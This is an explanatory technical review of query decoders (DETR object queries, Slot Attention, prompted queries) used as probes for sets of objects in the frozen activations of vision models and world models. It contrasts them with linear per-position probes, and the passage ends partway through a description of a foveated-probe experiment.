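# Cross-attention query decoders as probes for sets of objects in neural network activations

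## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

A query decoder is a small neural network that researchers train to list the objects in a scene using only the activations of another, usually larger, network. Activations are the vectors a network computes internally as it processes an input, in this case the scene. The decoder contains a handful of learned vectors called object queries. It uses each query to collect information from the activations and predict the attributes of one object, such as its colour, shape and location.

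The technique is attractive for networks that keep no separate place for each object, such as many vision models and many world models (networks that predict how their environment changes). To test whether such a network represents "a red cube, a blue ball and a red ball", a researcher can train a query decoder on its activations and check whether the decoder outputs the right list. But a right list has two possible explanations. The network may have already sorted the scene into objects, which the decoder then read, or it may have held something closer to a re-coded picture, from which the decoder, itself a trained network, computed the objects.

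### Activations, probes and attention

A vision transformer, the usual kind of network in this research, cuts an image into square patches and computes one vector per patch at each layer. A place that has its own vector is a position, or token. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* that the token is the smallest unit such a network has, so any grouping of features into objects must lie in relations between tokens. Segmentation is deciding which positions belong to the same object.

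A probe is a small model trained to predict a known property from another network's frozen activations. "Frozen" means that training changes only the probe. The simplest probes are linear: they compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, using learned weights, and treat it as a score for a property such as "red". A linear per-position probe applies the same weights to each position's vector separately, so it returns one answer per position and never combines positions. A probe's capacity is the range of functions it can learn. A query decoder has far more capacity than a linear probe because it can combine positions and usually passes the result through several nonlinear layers.

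A query decoder combines positions by attention. Each position has a key and a value, two vectors computed from its activations, and the query is a third vector. Attention scores each position by how well its key matches the query. Softmax then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, with the highest scores getting most of the weight, and the output is the weighted average of the values. If four positions each get about a quarter of the weight, the output is close to the plain average of their values. The step is called cross-attention when the query comes from one network and the keys and values come from another network's activations, as in a query decoder.

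A slot is a vector that a model's architecture reserves for one object, whereas distributed activations have no such reserved vector. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced a module that converts distributed activations into slots. A small number of slots compete for parts of the input over three rounds of attention. The output is a set, which has no order. Three objects can be listed in six equally correct orders, so the training procedure first has to pair predictions with true objects. The standard method is Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total error.

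*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, describes object queries as the central device of DETR, an object detector that Carion and colleagues published in 2020, and likens them to learned slot attention. Engineers designed both to find objects, so a probe built from either one can find objects itself, even though it is supposed to detect whether the network does.

### One scene, and three ways to store it

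A small scene makes the problem concrete. It is an invented illustration and comes from no study. A model processes an image as an 8 by 8 grid of tokens, and the image shows three objects on a plain background:

| Object | Rows (from the top) | Columns (from the left) |
|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 2–3 | 2–3 |
| Blue ball | 2–3 | 6–7 |
| Red ball | 6–7 | 4–5 |

Each object covers 4 tokens, which leaves 52 of the 64 for the background. The objects share attributes on purpose, so that counts of colours and shapes are not enough to recover the list. The scene holds two red things and one blue thing, and one cube and two balls, but a blue cube with two red balls would fit the same counts. A correct list has to match each colour to its shape and its place.

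The simplest way for the model to store this scene is to keep each object's attributes at the positions the object covers. The vector at row 6, column 4 carries "red" and "ball", the other three vectors on that ball carry much the same information, and the background vectors carry neither attribute. These positions are still not slots, since row 6, column 4 may show background in the next image. Twelve positions carry attributes but the list should have only three entries, so either the model or the decoder has to determine which positions belong to the same object.

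Some models do seem to keep information about an object in the tokens that the object covers. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5, models that answer questions about images. They overwrote an object's tokens with an average vector and asked the model for the object's bounding box. In the smaller LLaVA model, the localization score fell from 35.3 to 5.9 per cent, whereas overwriting a similar number of random tokens left it at 35.1. InternVL's score fell from 72.6 to 11.3 per cent, but by only about two points or less with random tokens. The experiment shows that these models need information in the object's tokens, but not that any one of those tokens would be enough on its own.

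A model could also spread an object's attributes over many positions. Every attention layer moves information between tokens, and the architecture does not confine "red" to the patches where it is visible. A probe might then have to combine several vectors, some of them from empty background, to recover the colour of the ball. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a similar alternative to local storage, in which certain background patches with unusually large vectors, known as register tokens, appear to hold information about the whole image. Schaumlöffel and colleagues also overwrote those tokens, and localization hardly changed. This is evidence against register tokens storing locations in LLaVA and InternVL, but it does not rule out spreading in other models or for other attributes.

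Finally, a model can put the whole scene into one vector. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model that does this for each video frame, using a summary token that the encoder computes alongside the patches. DINO-WM, a world model used for comparison in the paper, uses about 200 times as many tokens. In the example, the 64 vectors would shrink to one, which would have to represent all three objects. That would leave no positions to group and nothing for the decoder's attention to choose between.

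### What hangs on the answer

Researchers already base many of their claims about what world models represent on probes. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two such models, IRIS and DIAMOND, after they had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. A linear probe recovered the horizontal position of the Breakout ball with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The score was −1.31 from raw pixels and −1.21 from a model with random weights.

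A person can find the ball in the picture, so the pixels contained the information, but not in a form that a linear probe could use. IRIS and DIAMOND transformed it into such a form, and the claim that they represent the ball rests on that transformation. A more capable probe would weaken the contrast between pixels and activations. Object detectors routinely produce lists of objects from pixels, and nobody infers that the pixels already represent those objects one by one. If a query decoder did as well on pixels as on a world model's activations, its success would be no evidence that the world model had sorted anything into objects.

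Breakout also avoids an ambiguity that most scenes have. It has one ball and one paddle, so "the horizontal position of the ball" refers to a single number in every frame. In the three-object scene, the same phrase could refer to either of two numbers. Studying scenes with interchangeable objects, or with a varying number of them, requires a probe that returns a set. This is the reason to use a query decoder despite the doubt that its greater capacity introduces.

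### How directly anyone has tested it

As of late 2026, no published study appears to both train a full set decoder on the frozen activations of a world model without slots and check how much of the list of objects the decoder could have computed itself. The evidence comes from studies that each cover part of this.

*Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2023) is the nearest precedent. Their network processes videos of simple solid shapes that hide one another, passing each frame through a few bottleneck tokens. They froze the encoder and trained a new decoder to list the objects' boxes and shapes from one bottleneck token, picked at random at each training step. In a test image of eight objects, with ten tokens, the decoder accurately recovered one or a few objects from each of nine tokens and none from the tenth. Together,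 the tokens covered the whole scene with little overlap. Luo and colleagues concluded that the tokens were object-centric.

They also probed a single-token encoder that they had trained to track one golden object. The decoder recovered that object but did poorly on the others, so it could not supply what the token had lost. The result does not show how much the decoder processed the information that remained. The study also differs from the case at issue. Luo and colleagues meant the bottleneck tokens to act as slots, had pretrained the encoder on object detection, and describe their own probing as qualitative.

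*DINOv3* (2025) also comes close. It trained a DETR-style detector on a frozen vision transformer that has no slots, and the detector reached 65.6 mean average precision on COCO, a standard detection benchmark. This shows that a complete query decoder can work on distributed activations. But the detector was built to achieve a high score and has 100 million parameters, more than six times as many as the whole of LeWorldModel, so the score doesn't show how far the frozen network had already separated the objects.

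Other studies give the probe a pointer to each object, so it doesn't have to find the objects itself. Yin, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models*, tested whether a probe on each of ten frozen models, including a world model, could give the direction of an object that had left the camera's view. They built the query from earlier frames in which the object was visible. The average error ranged from 33 to 71 degrees. *Moving Off-the-Grid* (2024) also starts its queries from given points or boxes. These designs test whether information about a chosen object is available, which is a narrower question than whether a probe can read a list of objects from the activations.

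Some papers apply learned queries to frozen video models and world models, but use them to output something other than objects. The probe in *LeanWAM* (2026) uses 32 learned queries on a frozen video model to predict a sequence of actions. *Sparse Imagination for Efficient Visual World Model Planning* (2025) uses one learned query to predict the state of the environment as a whole. *H-JEPA* (2026) is a world model with one vector per frame at each of its levels. It uses learned queries to reconstruct the frame from a single vector, for illustration only, and a separate small probe for each named entity.

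*On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) is also a precedent for set prediction from a single vector, without attention. Its model takes one vector for the whole scene and predicts the properties of all the objects together. The paper warns that if the training targets always list the objects in a fixed sorted order, the predictor can exploit that order to score better than random guessing without any information from the image. *Probing the 3D Object-Level Understanding of Pre-Trained Detection Transformers* (2026) fits simple probes to a detector's own object queries, where the detector has already separated the objects.

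The evidence on segmentation alone is more direct. Li and colleagues trained a probe on pairs of patches to predict whether both belong to the same object. On DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, the probe was right 90.2 per cent of the time, against 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". (In the three-object scene, 18 of the 66 pairs of object patches lie on the same object, so always answering "different" would score about 73 per cent there too.) Ordinary vision transformers can thus encode much of the grouping that a query decoder needs.

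However, Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the same kind of probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class, such as the two balls, than two objects of different classes. The signal also weakened as the patches got further apart. Singal warns that an expressive probe can fit structure that the activations do not make readily available, and therefore repeated the distance measurement with three kinds of probe. The signal weakened with distance for all three, but on DINOv3 the drop in the predicted probability of "same object" between near and far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 across the probes.

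## How learned queries turn activations into a set of objects

DETR's decoder is a good model for a query probe because it consists of standard parts. The detector, by Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), has three stages. A convolutional network turns the image into a coarse grid of vectors, one for each block of 32 by 32 pixels. Six encoder layers then exchange information between the grid positions. Six decoder layers with 100 object queries read the result, and each query outputs one candidate object with a class and a bounding box. The standard version has 41.3 million parameters, with 23.5 million in the convolutional network and 17.8 million in the encoder and decoder.

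A researcher can turn this design into a probe by replacing the first two stages with the frozen model and training only the decoder. Keeping the encoder as well would give the probe more capacity, because the encoder layers mix information across positions before any query attends to them.

### How a query reads the positions

Let the frozen model have $N$ positions with activation vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$. In the three-object scene, $N$ is 64. The decoder has $K$ queries. Query $i$ has a learned vector $e_i$, which is the same for every image, and a working vector $h_i$, which starts at zero and changes at every layer.

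The decoder first computes a key and a value for each position, and a query vector for each query:

$$k_j = W_K(x_j + p_j), \qquad v_j = W_V\,x_j, \qquad q_i = W_Q(h_i + e_i)$$

The three $W$ matrices are learned, and $p_j$ is a position code, a vector that marks the row and column of position $j$. The decoder then scores every key against the query, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{N} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}$$

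Here $d$ is the length of the key and query vectors, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores in a moderate range. The sum in the denominator runs over positions. Each query therefore has a total weight of one to distribute over the image, and its distribution places no limit on where the other queries put theirs. The weighted average of the values then updates the working vector:

$$o_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_i + W_O\,o_i)$$

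LayerNorm rescales the numbers in a vector to a standard mean and spread. In practice, the decoder runs several of these attention steps, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joins their outputs before applying $W_O$. DETR has eight heads. A small two-layer network then transforms each working vector separately.

Suppose a query scores 5 at the four positions of the red ball and 0 at the other 60. The softmax gives the ball 91 per cent of the weight, so the average mostly describes the ball. With a score of 2 instead of 5, the ball gets only 33 per cent and the rest of the image dominates. If the query responds only to "red", the ball and the red cube both score 5 at their four positions. Each then gets 48 per cent of the weight, and the average is a blend that describes neither. The query can read one of them separately only if their keys differ, whether by encoding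 shape, location or which object each position belongs to.

In the first layer, $h_i$ is zero for every image, so $q_i$ is constant. Each head therefore acts as a linear per-position probe. Its score at position $j$ is a weighted sum of the numbers in $x_j$, with the same weights at every position, plus a term that depends only on $j$. From the second layer on, $h_i$ contains information read from the image by earlier layers, so the scores also depend on the rest of the image. A two-layer decoder could first pick out one red position and then collect the positions that resemble it, which is a simple form of segmentation.

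Position codes can also add information that the frozen model lacks. In DETR, they are added to the keys but not the values, so they affect which positions a query attends to but are not part of the average. The short sample program in Carion and colleagues' appendix instead adds the codes to the image vectors. A probe built that way could average the codes over the ball's four positions and output the ball's centre, even if the activations encoded that a red ball was present but not where it was. A good location score would then partly measure the probe's own codes. This risk follows from the formulas, and a researcher can check for it by training the probe without the codes.

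### From queries to a list of variable length

The cross-attention formula allows two queries to read the same ball. The decoder therefore also applies self-attention, which uses the same formulas but takes the keys and values from the queries' working vectors instead of the activations. Each query receives a weighted average of information from all the queries, so its vector can change when another query already covers the ball. In DETR, self-attention comes before cross-attention in every layer. The first layer can skip it because the working vectors are still zero and contain no information to exchange.

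After the last layer, the same output head processes each working vector separately. A linear layer with softmax predicts the class, and a three-layer network predicts the box's centre, height and width as fractions of the image size. A probe for the three-object scene would predict colour, shape and place instead. Since all the queries share the head, differences between their outputs must come from their learned vectors and what those vectors led them to read. Two queries with identical learned vectors would therefore give identical outputs for every image.

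DETR has a fixed number of queries, but the number of objects varies between images, so it adds a "no object" class. Images in COCO contain seven labelled objects on average, so about 93 of the 100 queries should predict "no object" for a typical image. Removing those predictions leaves a list of the right length.

The decoder also cannot list more objects than it has queries, and it can start missing objects before it reaches that limit. Carion and colleagues placed copies of one object on a 10 by 10 grid and varied how many were visible. DETR found every copy when up to 50 were visible, but only about 30 when all 100 were. They caution that such images are far from anything in the training data, so the misses could be due to the unusual images, the number of objects, or both. Likewise, when a probe misses objects in a crowded scene, the decoder may be at fault even if the activations represent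 those objects.

### Why the outputs cannot have a fixed order

A simpler design would order the objects, for example from left to right, and train output 1 to match the leftmost object, output 2 the next, and so on. This design fails when objects pass each other, because their order changes.

Suppose the red cube stays at column 3.0 while the blue ball rolls past it, from column 3.1 to column 2.9. The correct answer for output 1 changes from "red cube at 3.0" to "blue ball at 2.9", and output 2 has to make the opposite switch, although the ball has moved only a fifth of a column. The layers of a decoder are continuous functions, so a small enough change in the activations produces only a small change in the output. The decoder can only approximate the jump with a very steep slope, and close to the crossing it will give answers such as "half red, half blue".

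Listing the objects by colour would remove this particular jump, because the red cube would always come first, but colour can't determine the order of two identical red balls. If the balls circle each other for half a turn, each ends where the other began. The picture is then the same as at the start, so the list must be the same too. But if each output had followed its ball smoothly, the two entries would have changed places, so the outputs must jump somewhere along the way.

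Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, made this argument using the four corners of a rotating square. They called the difficulty the responsibility problem because each output is responsible for one element of the set. After a quarter turn, the corners occupy the same four points, so at some angle all four outputs must switch corners at once. They add that the problem doesn't arise for sets of pure labels, because one label can't change smoothly into another. Object lists, however, usually include locations, which do change smoothly. The review *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021) notes the same fault in methods that sort a set by a single feature.

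Changing the ordering rule doesn't remove the jumps. *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* (Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas, 2023) proves that when each element of a set has at least two coordinates, every rule for assigning the elements to fixed outputs is discontinuous at uncountably many sets, whether or not the rule sorts them. With a single number per object, sorting works, because the sorted numbers change continuously when two of them cross. In the example above, the column in output 1 moved only from 3.0 to 2.9, but the colour and shape jumped.

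### Matching predictions to objects

Hungarian matching lets the training procedure accept the objects in any order. If an image has $M$ true objects $y_1, \dots, y_M$, the procedure looks for the assignment $\sigma$ of objects to different queries that minimises the total cost:

$$\hat{\sigma} = \arg\min_{\sigma} \sum_{m=1}^{M} C\big(y_m, \hat{y}_{\sigma(m)}\big)$$

In DETR, the cost of pairing a true object of class $c$ and box $b$ with a prediction is

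$$C = -\hat{p}(c) + 5\,\lVert b - \hat{b}\rVert_1 + 2\,L_{\mathrm{iou}}(b, \hat{b})$$

where $\hat{p}(c)$ is the predicted probability of the correct class and $\hat{b}$ is the predicted box. The second term adds up the differences between the box coordinates. The third is low when the two boxes overlap well, and unlike the second it does not depend on their size. A probe for colour, shape and place would use the corresponding errors instead.

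A small example, again with invented numbers, has three queries and two objects:

| Query | Cost for object 1 | Cost for object 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A greedy procedure first matches query A with object 1, the pair with the lowest matching cost, at 0.2. It then matches B with object 2 at 0.9, for a total of 1.1. Matching A with object 2 and B with object 1 instead gives 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, the lowest of the six possible totals. Query C is left unmatched.

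Training then uses this pairing as the answer key. It adjusts A towards object 2, even though A's prediction was slightly closer to object 1, and B towards object 1. It pushes C towards "no object". The loss for one image is

$$L = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\Big[-\log \hat{p}_{\hat{\sigma}(m)}(c_m) + L_{\mathrm{box}}\Big] + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i\ \mathrm{unmatched}} -\log \hat{p}_i(\text{no object})$$

where $L_{\mathrm{box}}$ stands for the two box terms of the cost. If C gives "no object" a probability of 0.5, its contribution is 0.69 divided by ten, or about 0.07. Carion and colleagues introduced the factor of ten because unmatched queries far outnumber matched ones and would otherwise dominate the training.

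With 100 queries, there are about 80 trillion ways to pair seven objects with different queries, too many to try one by one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a number of steps that grows only with the cube of the size of the set.

The one-to-one rule is important for a probe that has to count. The Chamfer loss, an alternative that takes less compute, compares each prediction with the nearest true object and each true object with the nearest prediction. *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2019) points out that this loss is zero for the prediction {a, a, b} when the truth is {a, b, b}. A probe that reported two red balls and one blue cube would incur no loss if the scene held one red ball and two blue cubes, provided that the list contained no locations. Hungarian matching would penalise the extra ball. It also discourages duplicates, since only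 one of two queries that predict the same ball can be paired with it.

The loss in this form compares only outputs. It does not specify which positions a query should read or which positions belong together, so either the model or the decoder could do the grouping.

Matching also leaves part of the responsibility problem unsolved. It stops penalising a correct list for its order, but the decoder's outputs still form an ordered list, and the network still has to switch responsibility between them. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that reports the colours of two objects. Output 1 has learned to report blue, and output 2 reports the other colour, which is red in one image and green in another. When an image contains a red and a green object, output 1 has to report one of these colours, although it had only reported blue before. In *FSPool*, Zhang and colleagues report that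 existing auto-encoders for sets (networks that compress a set and then reconstruct it) could not reproduce rotating polygons with near-zero error, even when trained with a matching loss.

Spare queries probably reduce the problem for a decoder like DETR's. As a ball moves from one query's usual area to another's, the first query's probability of "no object" can rise gradually while the second's falls. In between, the list may contain the ball twice or not at all. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result, but it suggests that a query probe can make mistakes at such handovers even when the activations represent both balls clearly.

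### Learned queries, competing slots and prompted queries

DETR's queries are fixed after training, so the decoder starts from the same 100 vectors for every image. During training, these queries specialise in certain areas and box sizes. They contain no information about the particular scene, which is a strength in a probe, but the decoder's predictions depend partly on where objects tended to be in the training images.

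Slot Attention differs from DETR in how it initialises its slots and how it divides the image between them. Locatello and colleagues draw every slot's starting vector at random from one shared distribution, so no slot has a learned identity and any slot can represent any object. They argue that this avoids the discontinuities that arise when specialised outputs swap their contents. The number of slots can also change after training. A module trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well when given eleven slots. DETR's queries can't be extended this way because each is learned separately, so a new query would have no trained vector.

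The softmax in Slot Attention runs over the slots instead of the positions:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}\exp(q_l \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} a_{im}}$$

The first formula divides each position among the slots. The second rescales each slot's shares to sum to one, and the slot then takes the average of the values, weighted by $w_{ij}$. A recurrent unit (a small network that combines an old state with new input) updates the slot with this average before the next round.

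If a position on the red ball scores 3 with one slot and 1 with the only other slot, the first slot gets 88 per cent of the position and the second gets 12 per cent, whatever the scores elsewhere. The slots compete for each position because their shares must add up to 100 per cent. In a DETR decoder, by contrast, two queries can each put over 90 per cent of their weight on the same ball, and only self-attention and the matching loss discourage this overlap. Competition between slots requires the random start, because two slots with identical starting vectors would get equal shares everywhere and remain identical.

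Each position's shares add up to one across the slots, so the background must also be divided among them. Locatello and colleagues found that a uniform background usually spread over all the slots. A DETR query, by contrast, can give the background almost no weight.

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Mixture Module* (Kirilenko, Vorobyov and colleagues, 2023) describes Slot Attention as a learnable version of soft k-means. K-means clusters data by alternately assigning points to the nearest centres and moving each centre to the average of its points. A slot decoder used as a probe would therefore apply its own clustering algorithm to the frozen activations.

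They also point out that a slot that stores only the average of a group of vectors cannot distinguish two groups with the same average but different spreads, so their own module stores the spread as well. Each attention head of a query decoder has the same limit. If half the head's weight falls on one vector and half on another, its output is the same as if all the weight had fallen on a vector midway between them.

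A third design specifies which object each query reads. In the box-tracking readout of *Moving Off-the-Grid*, each query starts as an object's bounding box in the first frame of a video. A small network turns the four box coordinates into a vector of 512 numbers, and three cross-attention layers update it from the video model's activations. Another small network carries the updated vector forward to the next frame, where the cycle repeats. The queries do not attend to each other, so each object is tracked independently.

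A prompted query doesn't need matching or a "no object" class, because its starting box already determines which true object to compare it with. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted and the true box. The starting box also removes the responsibility problem. If two identical balls trade places, each query can still follow its own ball because the queries have different starting boxes.

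*Moving Off-the-Grid* scores its readouts by the overlap between predicted and true boxes, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect fit, leaving out the first frame. On synthetic videos of household objects, the frozen video model reached 0.793, a comparison model of the same capacity whose vectors stay tied to places in the image reached 0.730, and DINOv2 reached 0.738. On real driving videos, without further training of the readout, the scores were 0.730, 0.625 and 0.559, in the same order. The comparison model is the fairer baseline because it was trained on the same videos, whereas DINOv2 processes each frame separately. The scores show that a readout can use the activations to follow an object from a known starting box, but part of each score comes from the starting box itself, because an object that hardly moves still overlaps most of it.

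A researcher could use a question instead of a box. They could encode "the ball on the left" as a vector, use it as the query and train the decoder to output that ball's colour. The formulas stay the same because only the source of the query vector changes. But the question already implies that there is a ball with at least one neighbour to its right, so a correct answer would show less than a correct list produced without any prompt.

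### A query probe that does not output objects

A probe can have several learned queries without being a set decoder. In *Geometry-Guided Camera Motion Understanding in VideoLLMs*, Feng, Musunuri and Su (2026) used four learned queries to test whether the vision encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images and videos, represents how the camera moves. They modelled the probe on the Q-Former, which uses a few learned queries to condense image features for a language model.

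The dataset had about 12,000 one-second video segments, each with eight frames and labels for 15 basic camera motions such as "pan left" or "tilt up". The probe first reduces the frozen vectors to 768 numbers each. Two transformer blocks then pass information from these vectors to the four queries. A convolution over the queries merges them into a single vector, and a linear layer uses it to predict all 15 labels.

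This probe differs from a query decoder in its merging step. No query has its own output, so none has to represent a particular thing in the scene. The 15 labels are in the same order for every video, so training can compare output 1 with "label 1 present or absent" without first matching outputs to labels. Several labels can be correct at once, but they describe the whole segment, so the probe could not report that a segment contains two things of the same kind.

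The probe predicted the exact combination of labels for 45 per cent of the test segments, compared with 73.8 per cent for a classifier that used features from VGGT, a model for reconstructing three-dimensional scenes. Feng and colleagues also applied the probe at several depths of the encoder. Accuracy was highest at an early block, the first in which every position can attend to every other, and fell in later ones. This comparison is more informative than the 45 per cent figure, which depends on the probe as well as the encoder. Since the probe design was the same at every depth, the decline suggests that camera motion becomes harder to read in deeper layers, though it may still be present there.

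## What a linear probe at each position can and cannot read

A linear per-position probe is the simplest alternative to a query decoder. Its score for one attribute at position $j$ is

$$s_j = w \cdot x_j + b$$

Here $w$ holds the learned weights and $b$ is a constant. If such a probe predicts "red" accurately, a linear readout of "red" exists, but this does not show that the model itself stores colour linearly.

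### A map instead of a list

Linear probes can easily match a colour to a shape when the model stores both at the same position. In the three-object scene, a probe for "red" gives each of the 64 positions a score. If the model stores attributes at the positions that the objects cover, the eight positions on the red cube and the red ball score high and the other 56 score low. A probe for "ball" scores high at the eight positions on the two balls. Both probes score high only at the four positions of the red ball, so something there is both red and a ball. A single linear probe can also find these positions by adding the two scores. If each attribute contributes 1, only these four positions reach 2.

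The maps still don't list the objects. Eight red positions could belong to one large object, two medium ones or eight small ones. A researcher could count the separate red regions, which would work here because the cube and the ball don't touch, but would fail if two red balls touched or a post hid the middle of one ball. Counting regions is also a segmentation method that the researcher has added. The probe can't group positions into objects itself because it never compares two positions, which is why Li and colleagues needed a probe on pairs of patches.

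Training the probe to output an object number at each position would not help much either. The numbers would need a consistent order across images, which brings back the responsibility problem.

### Labels made from object masks

Training a per-position probe normally requires a correct label for every position. Row 6, column 4 is labeled "red" because the red ball covers it, so the researcher must already know the ball's outline. In synthetic scenes, the program that draws the objects can supply the outline as a mask, a record of which pixels belong to which object.

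Wang and Gao (2026), in *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology*, used such masks to study Qwen2.5-VL and a similar model, InternVL3. They generated 1,000 scenes of 6 to 12 simple coloured shapes and filmed each scene along a random camera path. Linear probes on the image-patch activations recovered colour and shape almost perfectly, but only partly recovered the objects' 3D positions.

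For their main analysis, Wang and Gao needed one vector per object. They computed it as a weighted average over patches:

$$h_o = \frac{\sum_p c_{o,p}\,h_p}{\sum_p c_{o,p}}$$

Here $h_p$ is the activation vector of patch $p$, and $c_{o,p}$ is the fraction of the patch that object $o$ covers according to the true mask. A patch entirely inside the object counts twice as much as one that the object half covers, and patches below a minimum coverage are excluded. Each object's vectors are then averaged over the video frames.

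Next, they separated what an object is from where it is. They averaged the vectors of, for example, every red cube across many scenes. Because the program had placed the objects at random, the effects of location tended to cancel, leaving a vector for "red cube". After they removed the directions that these averages span, the remaining vectors' positions along their three main directions of variation resembled the physical layout of the scenes, most clearly in the middle layers.

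This is evidence that the activations contain the layout, but the masks had already separated the objects and linked each one across frames, so the study doesn't show that the model had done either. No scene contains two objects with the same colour and shape, so the study also doesn't test interchangeable objects.

Wang and Gao also tested the model on questions about which objects are nearer or farther. Colour has no bearing on distance, yet shuffling the objects' colours changed 41.0 per cent of the answers, almost as many as scrambling the layout did (48.6 per cent).

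Averaging activations inside a true mask gives a benchmark for other probes, called the mask-pooled upper bound. It estimates how well a probe could do given a perfect segmentation. A query could exceed this bound if the model stores some of the ball's colour in background positions, because the query can attend to those positions while the mask excludes them.

A per-position probe can also learn from one label for the whole image, without masks. In *Can Visual World Models See Force?*, Tristram, Killeen and Navab (2026) tested whether frozen models represent how hard a gripper pushes or pulls on an object. Their probe scores every position with the same linear formula and takes the highest score as the predicted force. They trained it only on force-sensor measurements, with no information about where the contact was. For the image and video encoders and most of the world models, the highest-scoring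 position was still usually on the gripper or at the contact. A linear probe trained this way can therefore learn which positions matter. But taking the maximum reduces the scores to a single number, so if two grippers pushed at once, the probe would output only the larger force.

### One query is two linear probes

A query also learns where to look from whole-image labels, and in its simplest form it is closely related to a per-position probe. Suppose a decoder has one query, one attention head and one cross-attention layer, and a linear output head with weights $w$ follows directly. Leaving out constants and the value matrix for the moment, the output is

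$$w \cdot \sum_j \alpha_j x_j = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(w \cdot x_j)$$

On the left, the query averages the activation vectors and the head then scores the average. On the right, a linear probe scores every position and the query then averages the scores. The results are equal because both steps are weighted sums, which can be done in either order.

The attention weights $\alpha_j$ come from a second linear probe because, apart from any position codes, the scores in a decoder's first layer are linear in each position's vector:

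$$\frac{q \cdot W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d}} = u \cdot x_j, \qquad u = \frac{W_K^\top q}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The value and output matrices only change $w$ into another fixed set of weights, so the whole decoder consists of two linear per-position probes. The where-probe $u$ sets how much each position counts, and the what-probe $w$ gives the answer at each position. This follows from the attention formula.

Suppose the where-probe scores 5 on balls and 0 elsewhere, and the what-probe scores +1 for red, −1 for blue and 0 for background. As in the earlier example with scores of 5, a single ball gets 91 per cent of the weight and two balls get 48 per cent each. With only the red ball in the scene, the output is about 0.91, clearly indicating red. In the three-object scene, the red and blue balls' weighted scores cancel and the output is about 0, as if the balls had no colour.

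The same arithmetic shows that this query can't count. The weights always add up to one, so a second red ball mostly takes weight from the first. The balls' total weight rises only from 91 to 95 per cent, and the output hardly changes.

The softmax weights each position relative to the others, which a separate score at each position cannot do. If the activations encode height in the picture, a where-probe that adds "ball" and "high up" can favour the upper of two balls, wherever they are. If two positions each carry half of the signal for "red", which may be too weak to read from either one alone, a query can attend to both and combine them. But it can't determine whether two positions belong to the same object.

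Success with this restricted query is therefore strong evidence about the activations. If the query isolates one of two balls, a linear score must already distinguish their positions, unless the probe's own position codes supplied the difference. The evidence is weaker with a more complex decoder, because a nonlinear output head can compute new features from the average, and from the second layer on, the where-probe can change with the image. A decoder with several attention heads has several pairs of linear probes, and a nonlinear output head can combine their outputs.

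### How averaging hides a small object

A common alternative to attention is to average all the activation vectors and train a probe on the result. This is equivalent to using a query that gives every position the same weight, so it has a what-probe but no where-probe to select positions.

Suppose the red ball turns blue, and this changes each of its four activation vectors by the same amount $\Delta$ without affecting the other 60. The average then changes by

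$$\frac{4}{64}\Delta = \frac{1}{16}\Delta$$

A query with 0.8 of its attention on the ball changes by $0.8\,\Delta$ instead, if its attention weights stay the same. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) derives the general rule. If an edit affects $M$ of $N$ positions, averaging keeps $M/N$ of the change, while a query keeps a share roughly equal to its attention on those positions.

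A smaller change is not necessarily harder to read, because a linear probe can multiply it by 16. The difficulty is that the other objects also vary from image to image, and multiplying amplifies their variation too. Suppose eight other objects of the same size each vary independently by about as much as the target. Their combined effect on the average is about $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.8, times the target's. If a query gives the target 0.8 of its attention and divides the rest equally among the other eight, the target's effect is about 11 times as large as theirs. (These numbers are invented to show the mechanism.)

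Averaging also discards information about which attributes belong to the same object. If the activations encode colour and shape separately, the average contains only the total amounts of "red" and "ball" in the image. In the three-object scene, those totals would be the same for a blue cube with two red balls. The probe has to combine "red" and "ball" at each position before it averages. A query can do this because the softmax gives much more weight to positions that score on both.

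### One query against an average

Michalkiewicz and colleagues measured this difference on SigLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions. They kept the model frozen and changed only how a probe combined the model's 729 patch vectors. Their "foveated" probe uses a single query. It normalises each patch vector before scoring it but averages the unnormalised vectors.

Each image in the main task showed one target among 10 to 50 other objects on a white canvas of 384 by 384 pixels. The target was red, yellow or purple and either a circle or an upright triangle, which gives six possible answers. Some of the other objects shared its colour and others had a target shape, but none combined a target colour with a target shape. The probes trained on 6,000 such images, with only the correct answer as a label.

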